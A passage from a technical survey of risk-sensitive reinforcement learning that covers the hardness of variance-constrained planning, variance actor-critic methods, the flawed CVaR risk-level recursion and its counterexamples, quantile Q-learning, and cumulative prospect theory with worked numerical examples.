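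The model in this construction is fully known, and only the first step is random. Replacing the model with a simulator would not make the problem easier. If no equal split exists, every policy has a variance of at least 0.25, so a modest number of simulated episodes of the least variable policy would show whether one exists. A simulation method that reliably found this policy in polynomial time would therefore also solve the partition problem.

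Partition is easy when the integers are small because their sums take few values, and the same holds here. If the rewards are integers between $-K$ and $K$, the running total takes at most $2KT+1$ values over $T$ steps. With 10 states and 100 steps, there are about 20,000 combinations of state and running total when $K$ is 10, and about two billion when $K$ is a million. An algorithm is pseudopolynomial if its running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers rather than in their number of digits.

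Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a linear program to decide whether some policy has a mean return of exactly $m$ and a variance of at most $v$. Its unknowns are the joint probabilities, at each time, of being in each state with each running total of reward and taking each action. The mean and the second moment of the return are both linear in these probabilities. Once the mean is fixed at $m$, the variance is at most $v$ exactly when the second moment is at most $v + m^2$.

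If the mean only has to be at least $m$, a single program is not enough, because the achievable combinations of mean and variance do not form a convex set. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) illustrates this with an agent that twice adds or subtracts 1. The agent can guarantee a return of −2, 0 or 2, but it can only achieve a mean of 1 by randomising, which gives a variance of at least 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore solve one program for each interval on a grid of means. This approximates the best trade-off to any tolerance, in time polynomial in the inverse of the tolerance, and rounding extends the method to fractional rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether an exact pseudopolynomial algorithm exists, even for finding the smallest possible variance with no constraint on the mean.

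Forbidding memory makes the problem harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is strongly NP-hard for Markov policies, meaning it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof uses logical formulas made of clauses such as "$x_2$ or not $x_4$ or $x_5$". A random first step takes the agent to one of the clauses, where it picks one of the three parts, earning 1 for a plain variable and −1 for a negated one. It then moves to that variable's own state and adds or subtracts 1. The return is always 0 only if the agent cancels what it has just earned, which is easy if it keeps a running total. Without that total, the agent must do the same thing whenever it reaches the state for $x_4$, so its choices assign true or false to each variable, and zero variance is possible only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

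The proofs of the hardness result cover a fixed number of steps without discounting, although Prashanth and Fu describe the result as one about discounted problems. The 2013 article adds that the hardness extends easily to infinite horizons. For problems where an episode ends only on reaching a target, Piribauer and colleagues find that deciding whether the mean minus a multiple of the variance can exceed a given number is EXPTIME-hard. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

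These are worst-case results, and planning can still do well on particular problems. Xia and Yu use the fact that the variance is the smallest mean squared distance between the return and a fixed number $y$. For each $y$, ordinary planning with the running total finds the best policy, so only the search over $y$ remains. The best score as a function of $y$ consists of concave quadratic pieces and can have several peaks. Their algorithm sets $y$ to the mean of the current policy, plans again, and repeats until nothing changes. They guarantee only that it reaches a local optimum. In their tests, it found the global optimum in portfolio selection and queueing control, but only local optima in inventory management.

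### Learning with a recursive critic

An actor-critic method learns two things at once. The critic estimates the values of the current policy, and the actor uses the estimates to adjust the policy's parameters. For the variance, the critic can run temporal-difference learning on the second moment alongside the usual update for the mean:

$$M(S_t) \leftarrow M(S_t) + \eta\big[R_{t+1}^2 + 2R_{t+1}V(S_{t+1}) + M(S_{t+1}) - M(S_t)\big].$$

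Each update needs only one sampled next state, because every term in the recursion is a plain average. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) proves that this kind of learning converges for a fixed policy even when the critic approximates both quantities by weighted sums of features. The variance's lack of monotonicity matters for comparing policies, not for evaluating one. Prashanth and Fu write that it rules out temporal-difference learning for the variance, but they go on to describe this same second-moment method.

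A weakness of the method is that it computes the variance as a small difference between two large estimates. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 5, the second moment is 10,025, and a 1% error in it is about four times the variance. The estimated variance can also be negative, so Tamar and colleagues add a constraint that keeps it positive.

The actor has no comparable recursion. Changing an action at one state changes the mean there, which changes the first term of the total variance at every earlier state. The derivative of $M$ at the start state contains the derivative of $V$ at every state that may follow. With discounting, the derivative of the mean weights the visited states by powers of $\gamma$, while the derivative of the second moment weights them by powers of $\gamma^2$.

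Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, avoid these derivatives. They maximise the mean return subject to a limit on its variance, using a multiplier to penalise variance. Each policy update compares two simulations whose policies differ by a small random change to all the parameters at once, so two simulations are enough however many parameters there are. The critic estimates the mean and variance for each simulation. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The procedure converges to a local solution. In simulated traffic signal control, it made the return less variable but worse on average.

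For episodes that end, the 2012 method of Tamar and colleagues keeps running estimates of the mean and variance of the whole episode's return, rather than estimating values for individual states. It updates the policy with score-function gradients, which also lead only to a local optimum. They tested the method on an investor who chooses between a safe asset and one that pays more but may default. With a variance limit of 20, the learned policy earned less than the risk-neutral one but was less risky. When the method maximised the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, the investor almost never bought the risky asset.

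### A variance penalty without a variance critic

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li et al., 2026) replaces the variance critic with a statistic computed from the ordinary value estimates. One version measures how far each estimate has moved around its running average during training. The other keeps ten extra value tables, each trained on a random half of the experience, and measures how much they disagree. The algorithm caps the statistic, multiplies it by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the value of the next action in every update.

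The first test was a 12 × 12 grid with a goal reward of 50. Cells in a central region pay random rewards with the same mean as rewards elsewhere, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid them. Over ten random seeds, Q-learning with $\beta = 0.1$ and the first statistic reduced the variance of the return by 83%, from about 3000 to about 500, with a similar mean. The actor-critic versions matched or beat an earlier design with a separate variance critic. In a continuous version of the grid, they reduced the variance by 40–50% relative to a risk-neutral agent.

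In the second test, the agent adjusts a heater's current and voltage in a simulation of superconducting wire manufacturing. Panda and colleagues fitted the simulator to 58,240 measurements from a production line and added their own noise model, in which the output varies more near the limits of the controls and after abrupt adjustments. The table shows results for the first statistic, averaged over ten seeds with 40 episodes each.

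| $\beta$ | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Late-episode standard deviation of the wire's critical current (amperes) | Mean of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 55.4 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 28.2 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 14.1 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 9.6 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 21.3 | 53.43 |

The headline results are for $\beta = 0.01$, which reduced variation in the critical current (the most the wire can carry without loss) by 74% and variation in the return by 63%. It also lowered the average critical current by 6.3%, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes.

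The penalty, however, measures how unsettled the value estimates are, not the variance of the return. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty be bounded, so it would also hold for a bounded penalty unrelated to risk. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies may differ from those for the true variance. In the table, both the mean and the variance are higher at $\beta = 1$ than at 0.01. This is consistent with such a difference, because an agent that exactly maximised the mean minus $\beta$ times the variance could not have a higher mean or variance at a larger $\beta$. Imperfect optimisation could also produce this pattern.

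The proxy suits both tests because their risk comes from noisy individual rewards, which also keep the value estimates changing. It would fail in the example with a first reward of 0 or 10. Both second actions have deterministic outcomes, so their value estimates converge and the penalty fades. The agent would always add 10, leaving the variance at 25. The updates of Panda and colleagues choose actions recursively, but for a different objective that penalises each step separately.

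## Conditional value-at-risk and the risk-level recursion

Suppose an agent maximises CVaR at level 0.5 and chooses between a certain 0 and the gamble from the right state of the coin example, which pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The gamble has a CVaR of −20, so the agent takes the certain 0.

Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent faces this choice or receives 1000. Before the toss, the worst half of all episodes is the half in which the agent faces the choice. That half includes the gamble's wins as well as its losses, so a plan to gamble has a CVaR equal to the gamble's mean, 40. A plan to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent should plan to gamble.

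If the coin then sends the agent to the choice and the agent applies CVaR at level 0.5 again, it goes back to preferring the certain 0. It has learned nothing new about the gamble, but it now averages over the worst half of the outcomes at the choice, which is only the worst quarter of all episodes. To keep to its plan, the agent must use level 1 at the choice, because all the outcomes there belong to the original worst half.

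The right level depends on what happens on the other branch. If that branch gives 10 instead of 1000, as in the coin example, the worst half of the episodes contains all the outcomes of −50 but none of the 100s. The −50s make up 40% of the gamble's outcomes, so the matching level at the choice is 0.4. Gambling then has a CVaR of −14, and the certain 0 is better.

An agent can therefore compute the CVaR of a fixed policy recursively by tracking a risk level that changes after every random step, instead of a record of past rewards. The same approach fails for finding the best policy.

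### CVaR as a worst case with a budget

The recursion starts from a second formula for CVaR, its dual form. An adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $W$ and tries to make the mean as low as possible. No weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_W \big\{\, \mathbb{E}[W G] \;:\; 0 \le W \le 1/\alpha,\ \mathbb{E}[W] = 1 \,\big\}.$$

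At level 0.5 the adversary can at most double the probability of any outcome. In the coin example it doubles the probability of −50 from 0.2 to 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.6 to the outcome 10. The mean is then $-20 + 6 = -14$, as before.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, let this adversary act at every step. It may multiply the transition probabilities by different factors, but the product of these factors along any path must not exceed $1/\alpha$. The lowest mean return it can cause equals the CVaR of the whole return, so an agent that maximises CVaR also protects itself against a limited amount of error in its model.

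The budget also explains why the nested CVaR in the coin example was −20 and not −14. The nested measure gives the adversary a fresh budget at every step, so the adversary can double the probability of the right state to 1 and then double the probability of −50 from 0.4 to 0.8. Together these changes multiply the probability of ending at −50 by 4, while the static measure allows a factor of at most 2.

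### Splitting the level among the next states

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler turned the dual form into a recursion for a fixed policy. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the next state is $s$, and let $\zeta_s$ be the probability that the adversary gives it instead. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s \,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(G \mid s), \qquad \zeta_s \ge 0,\quad \sum_s \zeta_s = 1,\quad \alpha\zeta_s \le p_s.$$

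At the minimum, $\zeta_s$ is the share of the worst outcomes that pass through state $s$. The worst outcomes have total probability $\alpha$, so those that pass through $s$ have probability $\alpha\zeta_s$. Since the agent reaches $s$ with probability $p_s$, these outcomes make up a fraction $\alpha\zeta_s/p_s$ of all outcomes that pass through $s$, which is the new risk level.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. They group the adversary's weights by next state. Once the total for each state is fixed, the weights within one state do not restrict those within another, so the adversary can minimise separately in each state. Each of these minimisations is the dual form of a CVaR at the adjusted level.

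In the coin example, write $\zeta$ for the share of the right state, where the agent gambles. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and both states equally likely, the level there is also $\zeta$. The sum to minimise is

$$\theta_{\text{gamble}}(\zeta) = \max\{\,10 - 60\zeta,\; 90\zeta - 50\,\}.$$

The minimum is −14, at $\zeta = 0.4$. The recursion gives the correct CVaR and the correct level. Applying it over several steps requires the CVaR at every state for all risk levels, because the level needed at each state is not known in advance.

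### From evaluation to planning

Chow and colleagues put a maximum over actions into this recursion. In terms of rewards and without discounting, their value function for a state $s$ and a level $y$ is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \min_{\zeta} \sum_{s'} \zeta_{s'}\, V\big(s',\, y\,\zeta_{s'}/p_{s'}\big) \Big].$$

The agent starts at level $\alpha$, takes the maximising action, and updates its level with the minimising $\zeta$. Since the level is continuous, Chow and colleagues compute values at a limited number of levels and interpolate between them. They bound the resulting error and plan paths on a grid with thousands of states.

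The method seemed to have two large advantages. It adds the risk level to the state, which always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the running total of rewards that other methods add has no natural limits. A single run also appeared to give the best policy for every starting risk level. Chow and colleagues stated as theorems that the recursion has a unique solution, that this solution is the best possible CVaR, and that the policy derived from it is optimal.

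### The counterexample

In 2023 Hau and colleagues refuted the claims of optimality by adding one option to the coin example. In the right state, the agent can now take the gamble or accept a guaranteed 0. The left state still gives a reward of 10, and the risk level is 0.5.

There are two deterministic plans. The plan to gamble has a CVaR of −14. The plan to take the certain 0 gives a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its CVaR is 0. Randomising between the plans cannot help, because the CVaR of a mixture is never above that of its better component, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

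For the certain 0, the adversary minimises the sum $10 - 10\zeta$. The table shows both plans for several values of $\zeta$, with the larger value in the last column.

| $\zeta$ | Gamble | Certain 0 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Minimum over all $\zeta$ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

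The correct calculation finds the minimum for each plan and then takes the larger minimum, which is 0. The recursion takes the larger value for each $\zeta$ and then finds the minimum, which is 4:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\zeta}\theta_\pi(\zeta) = 0 \;<\; 4 = \min_{\zeta}\max_{\pi}\theta_\pi(\zeta).$$

No policy achieves a CVaR of 4. The recursion assumes the agent can respond to $\zeta$, taking the certain 0 when $\zeta$ is small and gambling when it is large. But $\zeta$ describes which outcomes turn out to be the worst under the plan the agent has already chosen, so the agent cannot observe it during the episode. Swapping a maximum and a minimum is valid only under special conditions, known as a saddle point, which Chow and colleagues had assumed to hold. Computing the values at more levels does not help, because 4 is the exact solution of the recursion.

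The recursion also does not determine which action to take here. At $\zeta = 0.6$ the agent arrives in the right state with level 0.6, where the gamble and the certain 0 both have a CVaR of 0. The certain 0 would be optimal, but the gamble would give −14.

Hau and colleagues also describe a problem in which every action the recursion might pick is wrong. The following payoffs reproduce their figures. The left state pays 200, the risk level is 0.5, and the agent has three options in the right state.

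| Option in the right state | True CVaR from the start |
|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 0 |
| −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | 0 |
| −100 or 300 with equal probability | 50 |

In the right state, the option with a CVaR of 50 is not the best at any risk level, because the certain 0 has a higher CVaR at levels below 0.5 and the gamble for 600 does at levels above 0.5. The recursion therefore discards the best option, chooses between the other two, and gives a value of 100 to a policy whose CVaR is 0. The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the stakes of the gamble rise from 600 to 6000, its CVaR from the start falls to −1350, while the recursion still gives it a value of 100.

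### Which methods the error affects

Several later methods used the same recursion. Hau and colleagues list a faster planning method by Silvestr Stanko and Karel Macek, a safety analysis for random systems by Margaret Chapman and colleagues, work by Rui Ding and Eugene Feinberg on computing optimal CVaR policies, and an extension by Marc Rigter and colleagues to cases where the agent's model is uncertain. Jin and colleagues applied the recursion to motion planning for automated vehicles. Chapman's group had already hinted that exchanging the maximum and minimum might not be valid.

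Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed for so long because the recursion is correct for any fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. The counterexample does not affect methods that add the running total to the state, since these use a different formula for CVaR. A similar risk-level recursion for entropic value-at-risk, a related tail measure, fails even for a fixed policy.

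The recursion can still give a useful bound. Moving the maximum inside the minimum can only raise the result, so the recursion's exact solution is an upper bound on the best possible CVaR. An agent can simulate the resulting policy to estimate its true CVaR, which is a lower bound. The bounds are 0 and 4 in the first counterexample, with the favourable choice of action, and 0 and 100 in the second, where they are too far apart to be very informative.

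### The gap between the value and the true CVaR

Godbout and Durand studied why the recursion goes wrong by comparing its value for a policy with the true CVaR of the behaviour the policy produces. The policies they consider choose actions from the state and the current risk level. They prove that the recursion's value is never below the true CVaR, and they give an exact condition for when it is above.

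The true CVaR comes from the adversary's best weights on whole episodes. To reproduce these weights step by step, the recursion needs a risk level for every point of every episode. The levels must multiply up to the right weights and respect the adversary's limits at each step, and at each level the policy must choose the action it actually takes at that point. If no set of levels meets all three conditions, the recursion overestimates the CVaR.

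In the problem with three options, suppose that the policy obtained from the recursion takes the certain 0 at levels up to 0.5 and the gamble for 600 above that. It starts at level 0.5 and arrives in the right state at level 0.5, so it takes the certain 0. The worst half of the episodes is then the half that passes through the right state. Evaluating that half requires level 1 in the right state, but at level 1 the policy would gamble. The recursion therefore never evaluates the certain 0 at the level its worst case requires, and it gives 100 instead of the correct value, 0.

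Markov policies on the original state have no such gap because their actions do not depend on the level, so Pflug and Pichler's original result still holds.

The same problem also shows that no single policy is optimal for every starting level. At a starting level of 0.25 the certain 0 is best, at 0.5 the option that gives −100 or 300 is best, and at 0.75 the gamble for 600 is best. In all three cases the matching level in the right state is 0.5, so a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same level. This result does not depend on the algorithm, so correcting the recursion cannot produce such a policy.

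Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. They still find the risk level attractive as a state variable because it is bounded, but they leave an exact algorithm that uses it to future work. They also leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent policy based on risk levels whose value is correct.

### Why the idea works for VaR

For VaR, the recursion on risk levels does find the best policy. The VaR at level $\alpha$ is at least $z$ if the probability of a return below $z$ is at most $\alpha$. The agent can treat $\alpha$ as an allowance for bad outcomes and divide it among the next states:

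$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{o}\; \min_s\; \mathrm{VaR}_{o_s}(G \mid s), \qquad \sum_s p_s\, o_s \le \alpha.$$

Here $o_s$ is the fraction of outcomes in state $s$ that may fall below the target. A better division of the allowance raises the target that the agent can guarantee, so the formula has a maximum over divisions where the CVaR formula has a minimum. The maxima over policies and divisions can always be taken in either order. The maximum over policies can also move inside the minimum over next states, because the agent chooses its later actions separately in each state.

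In the first counterexample at level 0.25, the plan to take the certain 0 has a VaR of 0. The plan to gamble returns −50 with probability only 0.2, so its VaR is 10. The recursion gives the right state an allowance of 0.4, which uses $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ of the total 0.25. At level 0.4 the gamble has a VaR of 100 and the certain 0 has a VaR of 0, so the agent gambles. The left state guarantees 10 with no allowance. The recursion takes the smaller of 100 and 10, which gives the correct VaR of 10. An agent that applied level 0.25 again in the right state would value the gamble at −50 and take the certain 0.

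These calculations define VaR slightly differently from before, as the largest $z$ such that the return is below $z$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The two definitions disagree only when a range of numbers qualifies as the quantile. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, the VaR at level 0.5 is 0 under the earlier definition and 1 under this one. In 2022, Xiaocheng Li, Huaiyang Zhong and Margaret Brandeau published a recursion of this type for the lower value. Hau and colleagues showed that it computes the upper value instead, and that computing the lower value requires the allowances to add up to strictly less than $\alpha$.

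### Learning the VaR recursion from samples

Dividing the allowance requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, removed this requirement by drawing the next risk level at random:

$$Q_t(s,\alpha,a) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\, r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(S_{t+1},\, U,\, a') \Big],$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the next state. The VaR is over the next state and $U$ together. Delage sketches the reason in his slides: picking a uniformly random level and reading off the corresponding quantile is one way to draw a sample from a distribution. The quantiles at the next state therefore contain the whole distribution of the later return, and the outer VaR reads the right quantile from the mixture.

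In the right state of the first counterexample, the best VaR is 0 at levels below 0.4, from the certain option, and 100 from 0.4 upwards, from the gamble. Mixing these values with the 10 from the left state gives 0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The quantiles of this mixture are the best achievable VaRs at each level. No single policy produces the mixture, because the 0 requires the certain option and the 100 requires the gamble.

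This also shows why solving the problem for VaR does not solve it for CVaR, even though CVaR is an average of VaRs. The average of the best VaRs up to level 0.5 is $(0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = 6$, but the best CVaR at that level is 0, because the average combines VaRs from two plans and the agent can follow only one.

To choose actions from the values, the agent keeps a target, which starts as the best VaR at level $\alpha$. After each step it subtracts the reward it received from the target and, with discounting, divides the result by $\gamma$. It then uses the smallest level at which the next state can still meet the target. In the example the target is 10, and the smallest sufficient level in the right state is 0.4, so the agent gambles. The agent's choices still depend on past rewards, now through the level.

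The agent can learn the values with a small change to Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning moves an estimate in proportion to the error. To learn a quantile, the agent instead moves the estimate up by a step proportional to $\alpha$ when the sampled target is above it, and down by a step proportional to $1-\alpha$ when the target is below it. The steps balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of the targets lies below the estimate, so the estimate is then the $\alpha$-quantile.

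Hau and colleagues use a finite grid of levels and round down, so the exact solution on the grid is a value that the resulting policy is guaranteed to reach. When outcomes are discrete, several numbers may be valid quantiles, and the estimates may keep moving among them. The algorithm therefore uses a slightly smoothed version of the steps, which has a single solution. Hau and colleagues prove that, with this change, the estimates converge under much the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning. The limit solves the smoothed recursion on the grid, so it approximates the best VaR.

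They tested the recursion on seven small problems with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, using 4,096 risk levels and 10,000 test episodes. The table shows the 25% quantile of the return for four of the problems. The nested version applies VaR at every step. The distributional version learns return distributions and picks each action by its VaR at the fixed level.

| Problem | VaR recursion | Nested VaR | Distributional VaR | Mean |
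|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff | −9.11 | −86.10 | −9.20 | −9.72 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −20.00 | −18.21 | −2.95 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 |
| Swimming up a river | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |

The recursion matched or beat every alternative on all seven problems. Its lead over the best alternative was below 4% on every problem except gambler's ruin, but no single alternative did well on all seven. The distributional version nearly matched the recursion on the cliff problem but did far worse on machine replacement, where even an agent that maximised the mean had a better quantile than the distributional version. In a separate test with 256 levels, the values learned from samples approached those computed from the known model.

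The VaR recursion may also help agents that maximise CVaR. The usual CVaR gradient uses only the worst episodes in each batch and discards the rest, which is most of the data. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add the average VaR over all levels up to $\alpha$ to the objective and train that part with a recursion that uses every episode. For any fixed policy this average equals the CVaR, so adding it does not change which policy is best. They restrict the search to Markov policies, partly because they expect the level-tracking policy to be hard to learn reliably with neural networks. In their experiments the combined method needed substantially less data than the CVaR gradient alone and sometimes found a cautious policy where other methods failed.

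## Prospect theory and distorted probabilities

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, a psychological model of choice, in 1979 and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Prashanth, Jie and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015) because they wanted systems such as traffic signals to produce outcomes that suit the people affected by them. CPT violates both independence and translation, and the best policy under it may need to randomise between actions. Randomising never helps an agent that maximises CVaR or the mean minus a variance penalty.

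### The CPT value of a lottery

The lottery from the coin example pays −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3, so its mean is 25. Its CPT value depends on a reference point, here 0, that separates gains from losses.

Gains and losses have separate utility functions. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give a gain of $x$ the utility $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ the disutility $2.25\,x^{0.88}$. The exponent makes each further unit count for less, so a gain of 10 has a utility of 7.6 and a gain of 100 only 57.5. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, and it gives a loss of 50 a disutility of 70.4, which is larger than the utility of a gain of 100. With the true probabilities, the lottery has an expected utility of 7.0, the same as a certain gain of 9.1.

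CPT also distorts the probabilities, using the curve

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\big(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}},$$

with $\eta = 0.61$ for gains ($w^+$) and $\eta = 0.69$ for losses ($w^-$). The curve raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. For gains, 0.05 becomes 0.13 and 0.95 becomes 0.79.

The curve applies to the probability of doing at least this well, or at least this badly. In the lottery, the chance of gaining at least 10 is 0.8, which becomes 0.607, and the chance of gaining 100 is 0.3, which becomes 0.318. The outcome 10 therefore gets the difference, 0.289, instead of 0.5. The loss gets 0.257 instead of 0.2. The CPT value is

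$$0.289 \times 7.6 + 0.318 \times 57.5 - 0.257 \times 70.4 \approx 2.4,$$

which is worth the same as a certain 2.7. The weights add up to 0.86. They need not add up to 1 when a gamble contains both gains and losses.

For any return $G$, with gain utility $u^+$ and loss disutility $u^-$, the definition is

$$\mathbb{C}(G) = \int_0^\infty w^+\big(P(u^+(G) > z)\big)\,dz \;-\; \int_0^\infty w^-\big(P(u^-(G) > z)\big)\,dz.$$

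If the utilities are straight lines with slope 1 and the weights equal the true probabilities, the prospect-theory value is the mean. The 1979 version of prospect theory distorted the probability of each outcome separately, so it could rank a plainly worse gamble above a better one. Distorting cumulative probabilities instead prevents this.

The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and certain sums. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning 100 at 14, and a 95% chance at only 78. For losses of 100, the corresponding values were −8 and −84. Individual answers were noisy, with an average correlation of 0.55 between a student's valuations of the same gamble in different sessions. Researchers still use the parameters as defaults, for instance for the simulated users in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026).

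### Why past rewards matter

Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether adding a constant to every outcome changes people's choices. The median subject found an even chance of −20 or 50 as attractive as an even chance of −50 or 112, and so would have preferred it to an even chance of −50 or 100. Adding 70 to every outcome reverses this preference. The two gambles become even chances of 50 or 120 and of 20 or 170. The median subject required only an even chance of 20 or 149 to match the first, and so would have preferred the second.

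An agent that has already collected 70 should therefore take the wider gamble, while one that has collected nothing should take the narrower one. The utility functions alone are enough to produce this reversal. Without probability weighting, the wider gamble scores −6.4 and the narrower one −0.1 before the 70 is added, and 52.9 and 49.4 afterwards.

Weighting can also make the past matter, because it treats gains and losses separately. *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*, by Jie, Prashanth and colleagues, describes the common preference for a certain 500 over an even chance of 1000, which reverses when both are losses, and explains it by the curved utilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the curved utility alone reduces the value of the gamble over gains to 455, weighting alone to 421, and both together to 374.

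### Why other branches matter

Even with linear utility, probability weighting violates the independence axiom. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between two bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One paid \$25,000 for certain. The other paid \$25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and \$75,000 if it rose by more. Sixty-eight percent of the managers chose the certain \$25,000.

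The managers then faced the same choice, except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 or fell. This time 77% preferred the chance of \$75,000. The options differ only when the index rises by at least 30, and those payoffs had not changed. Independence therefore requires the same choice both times, but 53% of the managers switched from the certain sum to the gamble.

The switch occurs because the weighting curve is steepest near 0 and 1. Giving up a small probability of a gain therefore reduces an option's value more when the gain was certain than when it was already uncertain. An agent with these preferences cannot choose between the options after a large rise unless it knows what the other branch would have paid.

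### Which risk measures are CPT values

A distortion risk measure applies a single weighting function to the whole distribution, without a reference point. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) prove that every such measure is a CPT value with straight utilities and linked weights:

$$w^+(p) = 1 - w^-(1-p).$$

The link makes the reference point irrelevant, so these measures satisfy translation. They violate only independence, and special cases such as the mean satisfy that too. The link also describes people's choices poorly. It implies that if one weight at probability 0.5 is below 0.5, the other is above it, but Tversky and Kahneman found both below 0.5 for all 25 students.

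CVaR and VaR are distortion risk measures. In terms of rewards, with a small $\alpha$ meaning more caution, their weights are as follows.

| Measure | Loss weight $w^-(p)$ | Gain weight $w^+(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $p/\alpha$, but at most 1 | $1-(1-p)/\alpha$, but at least 0 |
| VaR at level $\alpha$ | 0 below $\alpha$, 1 from $\alpha$ upwards | 0 up to $1-\alpha$, 1 above it |

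For the lottery at level 0.5, the CVaR weights give $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 50 = -14$, as before. Lepel and Barakat describe both the VaR and CVaR weights as discontinuous, but only the VaR weights jump. The CVaR weights have a corner but are continuous, as the usual definition of CPT requires.

Lepel and Barakat also incorrectly list the variance as a special case of the CPT value. The CPT value of a certain amount is its utility, while the variance of a certain amount is always 0. For the two to be equal, the utility would have to be 0 everywhere, which would make the CPT value of every lottery 0. The mean minus a variance penalty is not a CPT value either. It can be higher for a certain 10 than for a fair coin toss between 10 and 20, whereas a CPT value never falls when some outcomes improve and none get worse.

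### A policy that has to randomise

Lepel and Barakat give a one-step problem in which every deterministic policy is suboptimal. Action A pays 1. Action B pays 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. The utility is a straight line, and the weighting function strongly favours the best 10% of outcomes:

$$w^+(x) = \begin{cases} 5x & \text{if } x \le 0.1,\\ 0.5 + \tfrac{5}{9}(x - 0.1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

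If the agent chooses B with probability $p$, it gets at least 1 with probability $1 - p/2$ and 1.5 with probability $p/2$. The CPT value is therefore $w^+(1-p/2) + \tfrac12 w^+(p/2)$.

| Probability of B | Chance of 1.5 | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | $43/36 \approx 1.19$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | $13/12 \approx 1.08$ |

Choosing B with probability 0.2 gives exactly a 10% chance of the prize of 1.5. The weighting function turns this 10% into 50%, while the 10% chance of getting nothing lowers the value by only 0.056. Choosing B more often raises the chance of the prize, but the added chance gets much less weight, so 0.2 is the best choice.

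The agent makes one decision and starts with a running total of zero, so it has no history to remember. Adding the running total to the state therefore cannot make a deterministic policy optimal.

### Why an outer search cannot find it

The outer search over a number $y$ that handles the mean minus a multiple of the variance also works for CVaR, with different utilities. Both objectives have the form

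$$\Phi(G) = \max_y \mathbb{E}[f_y(G)].$$

The method works because the maximum over policies and the maximum over $y$ can be taken in either order.

Randomising between policies never improves an objective of this form. Suppose the agent follows one policy with probability $q$ and another otherwise. For each $y$, the mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the two policies' expected utilities, so it is no higher than the larger of them. The mixture's maximum over $y$ is therefore no higher than the larger of the two policies' maxima.

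In Lepel and Barakat's problem, the mixture has a CPT value of 1.19, while its parts have values of 1 and 1.08, so no family of functions $f_y$, however large, can represent this CPT value as a maximum of expected utilities. An outer search of this kind therefore cannot solve CPT problems in general.

If $w^+$ is convex (its slope never decreases) and $w^-$ is concave (its slope never increases), some deterministic policy that may use the history is optimal, because the CPT value of a mixture is at most the average of the values of its parts. CVaR's weights have these shapes. Lepel and Barakat leave open whether any weights other than the true probabilities guarantee an optimal deterministic policy, and this result partly answers that question.

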